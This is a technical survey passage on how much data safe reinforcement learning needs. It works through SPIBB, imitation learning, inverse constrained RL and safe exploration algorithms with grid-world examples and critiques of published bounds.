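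SPIBB compares the visit count of each state-action pair with a threshold N₀ that the user chooses. If a pair has fewer than N₀ visits, the new policy takes that action with the baseline's probability. The remaining probability in that state goes to whichever well-sampled action has the highest estimated value. For example, suppose that in 1,000 episodes the baseline went up from the start 900 times, right 80 times and down 20 times. With a threshold of 50, the new policy still goes down with the baseline's probability of 2%, and it gives the other 98% to up or right. This works because the baseline produced the data, so the records that follow a well-sampled action already include the baseline's rare actions at their usual rate.

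With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value falls short of the baseline's by at most

4H·V_max × √(2·ln(2SA·2^S/δ) / N₀) − (estimated improvement).

Unlike the earlier condition, this condition does not require any particular pair to reach N₀. A higher threshold strengthens the guarantee but leaves less of the policy open to change. The guarantee covers only total reward, so in a CMDP the new policy could still incur a higher cost than the baseline.

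Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on 100,000 random data sets from a 5×5 grid with four actions, where moves went in the intended direction 75% of the time. Planning in the plain empirical model improved on the baseline on average, but the worst 1% of runs produced very bad policies, sometimes even with large data sets, because the planner relied on lucky outcomes at state-action pairs with only one or two visits. With a threshold of 20 visits, SPIBB stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs and came close to the optimum on large data sets. Another method, which planned for the worst case within the confidence widths, did worse than the plain model because it kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of moving it toward the goal.

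The theorem does not guarantee these results. For a threshold of 20 on that grid, with δ = 0.05, the formula allows a loss of about 128, although no policy can earn more than 1. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a random policy instead of the baseline, thresholds of 10 or less were no longer completely safe with 20 or fewer episodes.

They also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely sampled action but not raise it. It has no safety guarantee, yet in most tests it was safer and earned more reward than the original. This advantage disappeared when the data were collected randomly. A low count is some evidence against an action only if a competent baseline chose the actions, because such a baseline tends to avoid bad ones.

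### The soft version and its failed guarantee

A threshold treats 49 visits and 51 visits quite differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an allowance in each state. The new policy π may differ from the baseline π_b as long as

Σ e(s,a)·|π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ allowance,

where the sum runs over the actions and e is a confidence width computed from the visit count. With e = √(2·ln(2SA/δ) / N), the counts of 900, 80 and 20 from the example give widths of 0.14, 0.46 and 0.91. An allowance of 0.1 then lets the learner move 17 percentage points of probability from up to right, but fewer than 10 from up to down.

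Nadjahi and colleagues proved a safety guarantee for this method, assuming that the average width at the next pair is at most κ times the width at the current pair, for some κ below 1/γ. This assumption limits how quickly uncertainty can grow along a route.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that the assumption fails in very simple problems. Suppose an action leads to one of k final states with equal probability, and the agent can reach these states in no other way. If the action has N visits, each final state has about N/k. Widths are proportional to 1/√N, so the average width at the next step is at least √k times the current one. With k = 2 this factor is 1.41, which exceeds 1/γ for every γ above 0.707. On randomly generated problems with discount factors above 0.6, Scholl and colleagues found no combination of baseline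 and data set that met the assumption for all pairs. The proof of safety therefore doesn't apply in these cases, but this doesn't show that the method's policies are worse than the baseline.

The corrected version, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, also requires the new policy's actions in every state to look at least as good on average as the baseline's, judged by the total rewards that followed each action in the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most the allowance × H × G_max, where G_max bounds the absolute value of an episode's total reward. The proof requires the recorded totals for each pair to be independent, which is doubtful for one long run because totals that start at nearby steps share most of their rewards.

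The guarantee needs a great deal of data to be useful. Scholl and colleagues used a problem with 25 states and 5 actions, in which a boat gets more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall. They allowed the new policy's value to fall at most 8 below the baseline's 29.5. To guarantee this, the original SPIBB needs a threshold of about 1.8 million visits per state-action pair, so it would return the baseline on any realistic data set. After a million steps, the corrected soft version reached 32.1 in the worst 1% of runs, or 35.4 with Maurer and Pontil's variance-based width. The best possible policy has a value of 43.1. When no meaningful guarantee was required, the best performer in the SPIBB family was another variant, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the allowance and has no proof of safety.

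### States that the expert never shows

If a learner only imitates the expert, the important quantity is its probability of reaching a state that is missing from the data. It doesn't need confidence widths for the transitions.

Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and let p be the probability that an episode visits state s. The probability that n recorded episodes all miss s and a new one visits it is p(1 − p)^n. This is largest at p = 1/(n + 1) and never exceeds 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. A new episode therefore enters some unseen state with probability at most S/(en), averaged over possible data sets. Until that happens, the copy and the expert act identically, and afterwards the copy can lose at most H in reward or add at most H in cost. The expected loss is at most

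HS/(en).

On the grid, 1,840 episodes keep the expected excess cost below 0.1. The bound shrinks as 1/n in the number of episodes n, instead of 1/√n, because states that are likely to matter are also likely to appear in the data.

In a CMDP, however, the best policy often has to randomise, and the learner must then estimate the expert's probabilities. If the expert goes straight with probability 2/3, the frequency observed in 1,000 episodes has a standard deviation of 0.015. An error of that size changes the expected cost by 0.022. The expert uses the whole budget, so a policy that copies the observed frequency would slightly exceed it for about half of all data sets.

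Small mistakes can also build up over an episode of H steps. If a policy copied from the expert errs with probability x at each step, and a mistake can leave it in unfamiliar states for the rest of the episode, its total loss can reach the order of H²x. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) cites earlier work showing that a learner needs some knowledge of the transitions to avoid this growth. The learner can use that knowledge to look for a way back to the expert's path.

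### Few demonstrations or little exploration

Apprenticeship learning works by matching the expert's occupancies. If the agent's occupancies match the expert's, its expected total reward and cost match too, so the learner doesn't need to know the reward or the cost. The algorithm of Shani and colleagues raises an artificial cost on state-action pairs the agent visits more often than the expert and lowers it on pairs the agent visits less often. The agent then shifts its policy towards lower artificial costs, with a bonus for pairs with few visits.

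After K episodes of its own and n from the expert, the agent's average shortfall, under whichever cost function is least favourable to it, is at most of the order of

√(H⁴S²A/K) + √(H³SA/n).

The agent can reduce the first term by exploring. The second comes from the difference between the expert's true occupancies and those in the recorded episodes, so exploration doesn't reduce it. Ignoring constants and log terms, it takes 400 million episodes of exploration to bring the first term down to 1 on the grid, and 800,000 expert episodes to do the same for the second. The second term can be very pessimistic, because the formula for copying an expert who never randomises requires only 184 episodes for a loss of 1.

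In a small test problem, Shani and colleagues found that the bonus for rarely visited pairs reduced the agent's losses for every number of expert episodes they tried. It still helped when the agent started with a transition model estimated from the expert's data. With plenty of expert episodes, simply copying the expert was enough.

*IL-SOAR* (Viel, Viano and Cevher, 2025) separates the two requirements in the same way. Up to log terms, its algorithm needs S⁴AH⁵/ε² exploration episodes and S²AH²/ε² expert episodes. The algorithm divides the agent's samples into several groups, estimates the transitions from each group and plans with the most favourable result, instead of adding a bonus computed from the counts. The estimates differ most where samples are scarce, so their spread serves as a confidence width. In the proof, the error at a pair still shrinks as 1/√(N + 1).

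This method is easy to use with neural networks, which have no table of counts. Viel and colleagues added it to existing imitation algorithms for four simulated walking and hopping robots, with 16 expert episodes each. The algorithms then needed about half as many episodes of their own to reach the same performance. The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from better exploration.

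### What a simulator can add

A simulator can supply visits that the expert's data lack. If the expert always takes the detour, 93 counts are zero, and raising each to 450 takes 41,850 simulator calls. In apprenticeship learning, simulator calls can replace the agent's own exploration, but the term √(H³SA/n) remains.

If the expert's policy is available as a program, the learner can also check its safety by running it in the simulator and measuring the costs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 74,000 simulated episodes are enough to estimate the expected cost to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. If the learner has only 1,000 recorded episodes and treats each episode's total cost as one sample, it can estimate the expected cost only to within 0.86, which is nearly the whole budget of 1.

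If the expert is a person who left only recordings, simulator calls cannot improve the estimates of that person's choices. The detour passes through 7 of the 25 squares. The simulator can show what every action does in the other 18, but not which action the expert would take there or whether the expert avoided the straight route because of a cost.

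## How many visits are needed when the cost is never observed and must be inferred from the expert?

Suppose the robot's simulator returns the next square but no cost. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), the robot assumes an action is costly if the expert avoids it even though it would earn more reward than the expert's choice. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that ICRL algorithms alternate between training a policy under the current guess at the constraint and revising that guess, until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

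A visit helps less when the learner must infer the cost from the expert than when it can measure the cost. In the setting of Yue and colleagues, the learner observes next states and expert actions, which help only indirectly, by showing what the expert does and how much reward it turns down.

### The costs that would explain the expert

Let V_r(s) and V_c(s) be the expected discounted reward and cost of following the expert from state s. Let Q_r(s,a) and Q_c(s,a) be the same totals if the agent first takes action a and only then follows the expert. The reward advantage A_r = Q_r − V_r is what a single departure from the expert's policy would gain, and the cost advantage A_c = Q_c − V_c is what it would add to the cost. Yue and colleagues call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and they describe the feasible costs by three conditions:

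- If the expert takes action a, then A_c = 0.
- If the expert avoids a and A_r is positive, then A_c is positive.
- If the expert avoids a and A_r is zero or negative, then A_c is zero or negative.

The last condition is a convention. The method assigns no cost to an action that earns no more than the expert's, because no cost is needed to explain why the expert avoids it.

Under these conditions A_c never has the opposite sign to A_r, so A_c = ζ·A_r for some ζ(s,a) ≥ 0. Since Q_c is the immediate cost plus γ times the expected V_c at the next state, every feasible cost has the form

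c(s,a) = ζ(s,a)·A_r(s,a) + V_c(s) − γ·PV_c(s,a).

The expert's behaviour doesn't identify a single cost because it leaves both ζ and V_c largely free. Doubling ζ makes every tempting action twice as costly without changing the expert's choices. The V_c terms add the same amount, V_c at the starting state, to the total cost of every policy.

On the grid with a budget of zero, this ambiguity can make a learned policy unsafe. A cost on the third hazardous square alone would explain the detour. But the robot can also reach the goal in six moves by crossing the first hazardous square and then joining the detour. A planner using the inferred cost would rate this route as highly as the expert's, although its true expected cost is 0.5. Yue and colleagues make the general point on their 2025 conference poster that a policy that earns no more than the expert may or may not violate the constraint.

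The three conditions apply only when the budget is zero, or when it is positive and the expert never randomises. They don't cover the best policy on the grid for a budget of 1, which goes straight with probability 2/3. Its two choices at the start have different expected costs, 1.5 and 0, so A_c can't be zero for both.

With a positive budget, the conditions are also too weak. Suppose an expert uses its whole budget of 1 and makes two decisions. At the first, another action would earn 1 more and cost 0.1 more. At the second, another action would earn 0.01 less and cost 1 less. These costs satisfy all three conditions, but changing both decisions would earn 0.99 more and cost 0.9 less, so the expert isn't optimal. A correct test needs a single exchange rate λ ≥ 0 between reward and cost, with A_r ≤ λ·A_c for every pair. No such λ exists in this example, because the first decision requires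 λ to be at least 10 and the second requires it to be at most 0.01.

### From two estimation errors to a width

The learner has to replace the transitions P and the expert's policy with estimates, which gives it an estimated set of feasible costs. To compare the two sets, Yue and colleagues take any cost c from the true set and insert its ζ and V_c into the estimated model. The result is a cost ĉ in the estimated set, and the difference is

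c − ĉ = ζ·(A_r − Â_r) − γ(P − P̂)V_c.

The last term also appears in the value-difference identity. V_c lies between 0 and C_max/(1−γ), where C_max is the largest possible cost of one step, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds this term by γC_max/(1−γ) × √(ℓ/2N).

The error in the reward advantage has two sources. Errors in the transitions affect both Q_r and V_r, and each can be wrong by γR_max/(1−γ)² × √(ℓ/2N), where R_max is the largest reward. Errors in the expert's policy add γ(1+γ)R_max/(1−γ)² times the same root. The proof then limits ζ to C_max/A_min, where A_min is the smallest nonzero size of any reward advantage. Adding everything up gives the width

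min{σ√(ℓ/2N), C_max}, with σ = γC_max·(R_max(3+γ)/A_min + 1 − γ)/(1−γ)².

The log term is ℓ = ln(36·SA·N²/δ). The factor 36 allows for six statements about each state-action pair, and the factor N² makes them hold for all visit counts at once.

For γ = 0.9, maximum reward and cost of 1 and A_min = 0.1, σ is 0.9 × 39.1/0.01, or about 3,500. With the grid's 100 pairs and δ = 0.05, a pair's width stays at its cap of 1 until that pair has about 310 million visits. Until then, the learner gains nothing from the bound, because it already knew that the cost lies between 0 and 1.

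Nearly all of σ comes from the error in the reward advantage divided by A_min, so the width falls below 1 roughly when the bound on that error falls below 0.1. The learner can then be sure whether an action that the expert avoids would have earned more.

Some steps in the 2024 version of the proof need correcting. It states the bound for any two costs, one from each set. This can't hold, because the two sets coincide when the estimates are perfect but still contain many different costs. The argument shows that each cost in one set has a close counterpart in the other. The formula for the estimated expert policy also divides the learner's own visits to (s,a) by its visits to s. If a robot tried all four actions equally often, the formula would estimate that the expert does too, so the numerator should count the expert's answers.

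The count used in the confidence width is a more serious problem. The reward advantage of an action depends on what happens afterwards, so even a million visits to one pair give little information about its advantage if the pairs that follow have one visit each. N should therefore be the smallest count among all the relevant pairs. The choice of count makes no difference if a simulator samples every pair equally.

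The limit on ζ can also be too low. It holds if the expert would incur no cost from any state, but after a wrong move even the expert may keep incurring costs. That move's cost advantage can then be as large as C_max/(1−γ), which raises σ in the example to about 35,000 and the number of visits more than a hundredfold.

### What σ does to the sample size

For a total error of ε in a policy's discounted cost, the width has to be (1−γ)ε, just as it had to be ε/H with a fixed horizon. Solving for N gives

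N = σ²ℓ / (2(1−γ)²ε²)

visits per pair, and a total of the order of σ²SA/((1−γ)²ε²) up to log terms. In the example, ε = 1 takes about 37 billion visits to each pair. If the learner could observe the cost, 450 visits would give the same width of 0.1.

σ² is roughly proportional to 1/((1−γ)⁴A_min²), so the total sample size grows as 1/((1−γ)⁶A_min²ε²). Doubling the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), therefore multiplies the sample size by about 64.

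A_min can make the bound large for reasons unrelated to safety, because it also covers actions that earn less than the expert's. With γ = 0.9, the smallest nonzero advantage on the grid has size 0.53 and comes from bumping into a wall six moves from the goal. This makes σ about 670, and the width becomes informative after about 10 million visits. If some useless action elsewhere lost only 0.01, σ would rise to about 35,000, but if it lost nothing, A_min would exclude it. The true difficulty of inferring the cost can't depend so sharply on an action that hardly affects the reward.

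The bound therefore gives a sufficient number of samples, once the proof is corrected, but it is a poor estimate of how many are necessary. On the grid, where moves rarely slip, a few dozen samples of each move would usually show that the straight route is two moves shorter. The bound has to cover problems where the reward advantage depends on small probabilities many steps ahead. It also allows for the full range of future rewards at every step, which the variance argument for policy values showed to be too pessimistic.

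### Answers from the expert

If the expert is known never to randomise, one answer from it in each state is enough to learn its policy. The policy error then disappears, the factor 3+γ in σ falls to 2, and σ in the example drops from 3,519 to 1,809. That alone reduces the number of visits needed to about a quarter.

Experts that randomise are harder to learn from, because rare choices may be missing from the data. Suppose an expert goes straight through the hazard in 5% of episodes to use up a small budget. There is a 36% chance that 20 answers at the starting square contain only the detour, and the learner would then treat the hazard as forbidden when it is allowed occasionally. About 150 answers reduce this chance to 0.05%. For this kind of problem, confidence-aware ICRL lets the user set the required probability that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one, and indicates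 when there are too few demonstrations to reach it.

The learner also needs to know what the expert would do in states the expert would never enter, which neither a simulator nor recordings can show. For example, the reward advantage of entering a hazardous square depends on what the expert would do there.

### Exploring in order to infer a cost

Without a simulator, the learner has to plan its own visits. Yue and colleagues propose two algorithms for this. BEAR (bounded error aggregate reduction) uses the current confidence width of each pair as a reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning method then finds a policy that maximizes this reward, the agent follows it for some episodes, and the widths shrink. BEAR stops when the largest width is at most (1−γ)ε. Because this rule uses the largest width, the problem with counts at later pairs does not affect BEAR's guarantee.

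The sample bound for BEAR has the same order as the bound for equal sampling with a simulator. The proof works out how many visits each pair needs and adds them up, which is correct for a simulator. But an exploring agent makes many other visits on the way to a rare pair. If the robot can reach a pair in at most 1% of episodes, and only once in each, then 310 million visits take at least 31 billion episodes. The stated bound doesn't include the extra sampling needed to reach rare pairs.

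PCSE (policy-constrained strategic exploration) reduces uncertainty only about policies that could be optimal. These have an estimated cost close to the lowest possible and an estimated reward at least comparable to that of the best safe policy. Exploring high-reward policies is useful because a constraint matters only where it stops the agent from getting more reward. As written in the 2024 version, the reward condition requires a policy's estimated reward to exceed the estimated best by a margin, which could exclude the optimal policy. The condition should instead allow estimated rewards that fall below the estimated best by up to that margin.

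PCSE has the same worst-case bound as BEAR and a second bound of the order of

σ²(6ε′ + b)²SA / (g²ε²),

where ε′ is the accuracy in the previous round, b is the budget and g is the smallest cost advantage over the policy with the lowest cost. It is meant to show that inference is easier when wrong actions are clearly more costly and the budget is tight. But the actions of the lowest-cost policy have an advantage of zero over themselves, so g is zero, and the condition in the proof would require a width of zero. The first bound is therefore the only usable one.

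The experiments give better evidence for PCSE. Yue and colleagues used four 7×7 gridworlds with eight actions, in which 5% of actions moved the agent in a random direction instead. The goal gave a reward of 1, constrained squares had a cost of 1, and episodes lasted up to 50 steps. They compared BEAR and PCSE with random, ε-greedy, maximum-entropy and upper-confidence-bound exploration, using five random seeds. The policies learned from the inferred costs gradually approached the expert's reward and cost, and PCSE needed the fewest samples. The poster for the 2025 version reports that PCSE beat six other methods instead of five.

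In two of the four gridworlds, the learner recovered only part of the true constraint. The other constrained squares offered no extra reward, so reward alone could explain why the expert avoided them. The same ambiguity arose on the 5×5 grid, and collecting more samples does not remove it.

The guarantees that the confidence widths provide explain little of these results. A 7×7 grid with eight actions has 392 state-action pairs, and with σ = 3,519 the agent would need about 2.5 billion episodes before every width fell below 1. Yue and colleagues ran the experiments on a desktop computer, so they probably ran far fewer. Widths that are far too large can still guide exploration well, because the agent only needs to rank the pairs by uncertainty.

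They also tested PCSE in a continuous 5-by-5-metre maze, where a ball must reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell. Because the same exact state rarely recurs, they replace its visit count with a density model's estimate of its probability, multiplied by the number of observations. The guarantee for the tabular setting doesn't cover this substitution.

### Inferring a reward instead

A learner can also use inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that would make the expert's policy optimal, without separating reward from cost. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate why the learner must observe transitions as well as the expert's answers. An agent can take one of four paths to different objects, and the expert recommends one. The expert may prefer the treasure at the end of another path but know that it is very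 hard to reach. Only an agent that has explored the paths can tell whether a recommendation reflects the expert's preferences or the difficulty of the route.

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL, explores where the inferred reward is most uncertain. Metelli and colleagues had earlier bounded the number of samples for a learner with a simulator. AceIRL doesn't need a simulator, and in the worst case it still matches the sample size of active methods that do. For equal sampling with a simulator, Lindner and colleagues derive a bound of order H⁵R_max²SA/ε² when the reward may change from step to step, with H⁴ replacing H⁵ when it may not. On the grid with horizon 20, the confidence width at the first step falls below 1 after about 120,000 samples per state-action pair and step.

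The bound is smaller than the one for ICRL because the error at a pair depends only on the estimated transitions and expert policy at that pair. The learner doesn't need to estimate what an avoided action would have earned under a known reward, so the bound doesn't depend on A_min or the errors at later pairs.

Inverse reward correction lies between the two approaches. The learner keeps the known reward and looks for a correction that, when added to it, makes the expert's policy optimal. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude that ICRL needs more samples than this method by a factor of 1/(1−γ)². They also restate the ICRL width with an extra factor of √3 in σ, which triples the visits before log terms. The table uses γ = 0.9, A_min = 0.1 and the grid's 100 pairs.

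| What the learner estimates | Visits per pair for a width of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| A cost it can observe, count fixed in advance | 450 |
| A cost it can observe, all counts at once | 1,200 |
| A reward correction | 2.6 million |
| An unobserved cost, 2024 width | 37 billion |
| An unobserved cost, with the extra √3 | 113 billion |

In this example, the formula for ICRL gives about 44,000 times as many visits as the formula for reward correction. The stated factor of 1/(1−γ)² explains only a factor of 100, A_min contributes another factor of 100, and constants and logarithms make up the rest. The formulas are all upper bounds, and Yue, Li and Liu leave lower bounds for ICRL to future work, so part of the gap may come from the proofs rather than the problem.

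Learning a reward correction takes fewer visits than inferring a cost, but it is less safe when the task changes. Suppose the robot has learned a correction of −3 for the straight route. It avoids the route because, without the correction, the route earns only 2 more than the detour. If the reward at the goal later becomes 2 per step, the straight route earns 4 more, which outweighs the correction, and the robot takes it. An inferred cost with a budget of zero would still forbid the route. Yue, Wang and colleagues prove that a transferred cost preserves safety in regions that are critical in both environments, whereas changes in reward or dynamics can cancel out a correction. Even the transferred cost may fail to protect the robot in squares where no cost was inferred because entering them previously gained no reward.

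A reward can also fail on the original task. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that some CMDPs have only randomised optimal policies, while every unconstrained problem has a deterministic optimal policy. On the grid with a budget of 1, any reward that makes the 2/3 mixture optimal must value both routes equally. Always going straight is then also optimal, although its expected cost of 1.5 exceeds the budget. They also show that a single penalty may not explain two experts with the same constraint. If one expert's goal gives a reward of 1 per step and another's gives 2, the penalty on the straight route must exceed the penalty on the detour by exactly 2 for the first expert and 4 for the second.

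Even an inferred cost can become inaccurate when the dynamics change. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not only those where it has already happened. For example, a careful driver avoids being ten metres from a wall at high speed, so the learner marks that state as forbidden. A car with better brakes may be able to stop in time from there, while one with worse brakes may need a larger forbidden region.

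### Safe demonstrations with unknown rewards

CoCoRL (convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning), by Lindner, Chen and colleagues, takes demonstrations from several experts who may pursue different, unknown rewards but respect the same constraints. Cost is linear in occupancy, so if two policies stay within the budget, any policy whose occupancies are a weighted average of theirs does too. The learner can therefore choose any policy whose occupancies lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated ones, without knowing the costs or the budget.

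If one expert takes the detour and another goes straight with probability 2/3, the robot can mix their policies in any proportion, but it can't go straight with probability above 2/3, because no mixture does. This restriction is unavoidable because, for every policy outside the convex hull of the experts' policies, there are costs and rewards under which all the experts are optimal and that policy is unsafe. With a single expert, the robot can only copy that expert's policy.

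The relevant count is the number of episodes per expert. For a tolerance of ε on the budget, the theorem requires more than d·ln(nk/δ)/(2ε²(1−γ)) episodes from each of k experts, where d is the number of features and n the number of constraints. With the grid's 100 pairs as features, ten experts, one constraint, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 265,000 episodes per expert.

A more direct argument gives about 26,000. Each episode has a total cost between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Nobody observes this cost, but Hoeffding's inequality still applies to its average, so with high probability the recorded episodes of each expert have an average cost of at most the budget plus ε. The same bound then holds for any policy in the hull of the recorded occupancies. The argument needs ln(nk/δ)/(2ε²(1−γ)²) episodes per expert, which does not depend on the number of features.

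Safety requires only that the experts are safe. For the learned policy to become optimal on new tasks, the experts must also be optimal, or nearly so, and pursue varied goals. Each optimal expert can reveal one corner of the true safe set, and the learner must see all the corners that matter. For a set with ten corners and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 1,057 experts, and realistic sets have many more corners. For experts who only tend towards better policies, the bound contains a factor e^(βd/(1−γ)), where β measures how strongly they prefer higher rewards. With β = 1 and the grid's d = 100 features, that factor is e^1000. The theorem shows that the method eventually converges, but the bound is too large to be a useful estimate of how soon.

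### When the expert is not optimal

ICRL depends on the expert's optimality much more than CoCoRL does. If an expert overlooks a harmless shortcut or avoids it out of habit, the learner infers a cost that doesn't exist. An expert that breaks the constraint is more dangerous, since the learner treats the expert's actions as acceptable.

An ICRL learner can't tell from a single expert's behaviour that the assumption is false. Any deterministic policy becomes the only safe policy, and therefore the optimal one, if every action it avoids has a cost of 1 and the budget is zero, so the learner can explain any such policy as the result of a constraint.

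Allowing for random mistakes helps somewhat. A common model assumes that the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value). Suppose β is 1 and the expert has two actions, but avoids the one that would earn 0.1 more. If that action had no cost, the expert would choose it 52.5% of the time. The chance of avoiding it in 12 independent answers would be about 0.0001, so a dozen answers are strong evidence of a cost. But this calculation assumes that each answer is a new decision, and an expert who doesn't know about the shortcut will avoid it in every answer, whether or not it has a cost.

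Having several experts with different known rewards makes it possible to test whether an expert is optimal. Suppose the budget is zero and one expert rejects a route that would earn it more reward, although every step of that route appears in the demonstrations of experts known to be safe. The route can't have a cost, so the expert who avoids it isn't optimal, and a learner should not infer a constraint from that choice.

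## How can an agent explore safely while the widths are still large?

Suppose the robot can observe its costs again but has no simulator. It has to learn in the real hazardous squares, and the policy it follows in each episode must have an expected cost of at most 1. This is stricter than meeting the budget on average. A robot that alternated between policies with expected costs of 1.5 and 0.5 would average 1 but exceed the budget in every other episode. Yu and colleagues therefore add up only the amounts by which each policy's expected cost exceeds the budget, so a policy below the budget can't offset one above it.

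Although the agent must stay safe while it learns, it is allowed to earn less reward. This loss is usually measured by the regret, which is the expected reward of the best safe policy minus that of the policy the agent followed, summed over all K episodes.

### One width, added to both reward and cost

Before each episode, the agent adds a multiple of the confidence width to every estimated reward and the width itself to every estimated cost. It then follows the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose inflated cost is within the budget.

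The addition to the cost keeps the agent safe. An untried pair has an estimated cost of zero, so without it the robot would start by going straight through the hazard, at an expected cost of 1.5, and would find out that this breaks the budget only from the costs it incurred. The addition to the reward makes the agent explore. If an untried square paid a large reward, its estimate would also be zero, and a planner that trusted the estimate might never send the robot there. (In Optimistic-GMBL, the search over models served to keep the planning problem solvable, since the simulator already supplied the exploration.)

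Both additions are largest at rarely visited pairs, where one encourages visits and the other discourages them. Suppose the robot knows the transitions and has taken the detour 1,000 times. Its inflated cost for the detour is 0.65. The straight route uses four pairs that the robot has never tried, each of which could cost up to 1, so that route's inflated cost is 4.29. The robot can take the straight route with probability 0.095, because the mixture of the two routes then has an inflated cost of exactly 1. Each trip on the straight route narrows the widths there and allows the robot to take it more often, so the probability approaches the true limit of 2/3.

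The bonus on the reward has to be larger than the width, because inflating the costs may exclude the best policy. Let W* be the sum of the widths along the best policy, weighted by its occupancies, and let W₀ be the same sum for a known safe policy with slack ζ. (In this section ζ is the slack of that policy, which need not be the safest one.) An estimated cost can be too high by one width, and the planner adds another, so the best policy has an inflated cost of at most b + 2W* and the safe policy has one of at most b − ζ + 2W₀. If the agent follows the best policy with probability x and the safe policy otherwise, the mixture fits the budget when

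x·2W* = (1 − x)(ζ − 2W₀).

The mixture can earn up to (1 − x)H less than the best policy. Suppose that the bonus is 1 + m widths, where the first width covers the error in the estimated reward. The other m widths add m(xW* + (1 − x)W₀) to the mixture's predicted reward, which by the equation above equals m(1 − x)ζ/2. This makes up for the loss if

m ≥ 2H/ζ.

With this bonus, the planner's predicted reward is never below the true optimum, even when the best policy is not yet allowed. On the grid, ζ is 1 for the detour, so m is 40, which allows for the detour earning up to H = 20 less than the best policy. It actually earns only 4/3 less, so m = 8/3 would be enough, but the robot doesn't know that in advance.

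### Starting with a policy known to be safe

Before the first episode, every width is at its maximum, so every policy has an inflated cost of 20 and the planning problem has no solution. The agent therefore follows the known safe policy until the widths along it are small enough.

Suppose for a moment that the budget on the grid is 2, which gives the detour a slack of 2. The widths over its 20 steps must then add up to at most 2, or 0.1 per step on average. About 450 visits to each pair on the route achieve this. In general the average width has to be ζ/H, and solving √(log term / 2N) = ζ/H for N gives

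N = H² × log term / (2ζ²).

The number of visits therefore grows as 1/ζ². With the actual budget of 1, the slack is 1, and each pair needs about 1,800 visits.

The robot needs fewer than 1,800 episodes because each episode includes 14 visits to the goal. After K episodes, a pair with occupancy q has Kq visits and adds q·√(log term / 2Kq) to the sum. The total is √(log term / 2K) times the sum of √q over the pairs, which is 6 + √14 for the detour. The total falls below 2 after about 110 episodes and below 1 after about 430.

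These numbers assume that the safe policy never incurs a cost, so its estimated cost is zero. If it did incur costs, the estimate could be too high by a full width, and the agent would have to allow for twice the sum, which takes four times as many episodes. If no cost has been observed under the policy, the agent can use the exact bound for pairs without a cost, which shrinks as 1/N. Each of the seven pairs then adds about 8.3/K to the inflated cost. The starting phase ends in fewer than 60 episodes, and its length grows only as 1/ζ.

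When the safe policy's inflated cost only just fits the budget, the agent still has no room to try anything else. OptPess-LP, an algorithm from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), therefore waits before exploring until this inflated cost is below the midpoint between the safe policy's true cost and the budget. Infinitely many policies close to the safe one are then permitted, and the agent can start to move away from it.

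### Why the regret grows as √K

The agent can follow a poor policy only if its confidence widths make that policy look good, and following the policy narrows those widths. A counting argument then bounds the regret.

The predicted reward of the chosen policy is at least the true optimum, and it exceeds the policy's true reward by at most 2 + m times the policy's summed width. The regret is therefore at most 2 + m times the sum of the widths at all the pairs the agent visits. (The proofs treat the difference between expected and actual visits separately.)

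At a pair with n visits so far, the width is proportional to 1/√n. For every n ≥ 1,

√n − √(n − 1) = 1/(√n + √(n − 1)) ≥ 1/(2√n).

Adding this up from n = 1 to N, the left-hand side collapses to √N, which gives

1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N.

The first visit to a pair, when the agent has no data on it, adds at most 1 to the sum. So 10,000 visits to one pair contribute about 200, and four times as many contribute only twice as much.

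The agent makes KH visits in total, spread over SA pairs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of 2√N(s,a) over all pairs is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and it is then 2√(SA·KH). With m = 2H/ζ, the regret for known transitions is at most about

(2 + 2H/ζ) × √(2 × log term × SAHK).

The total loss over K episodes grows as √K, so the average loss per episode falls as 1/√K. Reaching an average loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes, the same dependence on ε as with a simulator.

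After a million episodes on the grid, the bound on the average loss is 13.5, only slightly below the 15⅓ that is the most any policy can lose. A robot that always took the detour would lose only 4/3 per episode, and the bound doesn't fall below that until about 120 million episodes. The bound is this loose because it must hold even if 100 pairs are equally relevant and the safe policy earns nothing.

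### From OptPess-LP to DOPE and DOPE+

When the agent doesn't know the transitions, the amount it adds to the estimated cost must also cover errors in its transition estimates. Three algorithms do this, each more tightly than the last. All three assume that the agent knows a safe policy and its expected cost, although Liu and colleagues also give a version of OptPess-LP that doesn't need that cost. They guarantee that, with high probability, the policy in every episode stays within the budget.

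OptPess-LP uses the same width β for the reward, the cost and every transition probability. Future cost is at most H, so an error of β in each of S probabilities can change the expected future cost by up to HSβ. The algorithm therefore adds (1 + HS)β to the estimated cost of each state-action pair. On the grid, it adds 501β to the cost and a bonus of more than 40,000β to the reward. It plans only in the empirical model, so an ordinary linear program is enough.

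This is safe but extremely cautious. If the robot takes the detour without slipping, its inflated cost after K episodes is 20 × 501β. In a run of 100 billion episodes, the robot needs about 17 billion to satisfy the rule for leaving the starting phase, compared with about 430 when the transitions are known. The main text of Liu and colleagues' paper contains proofs but no experiments.

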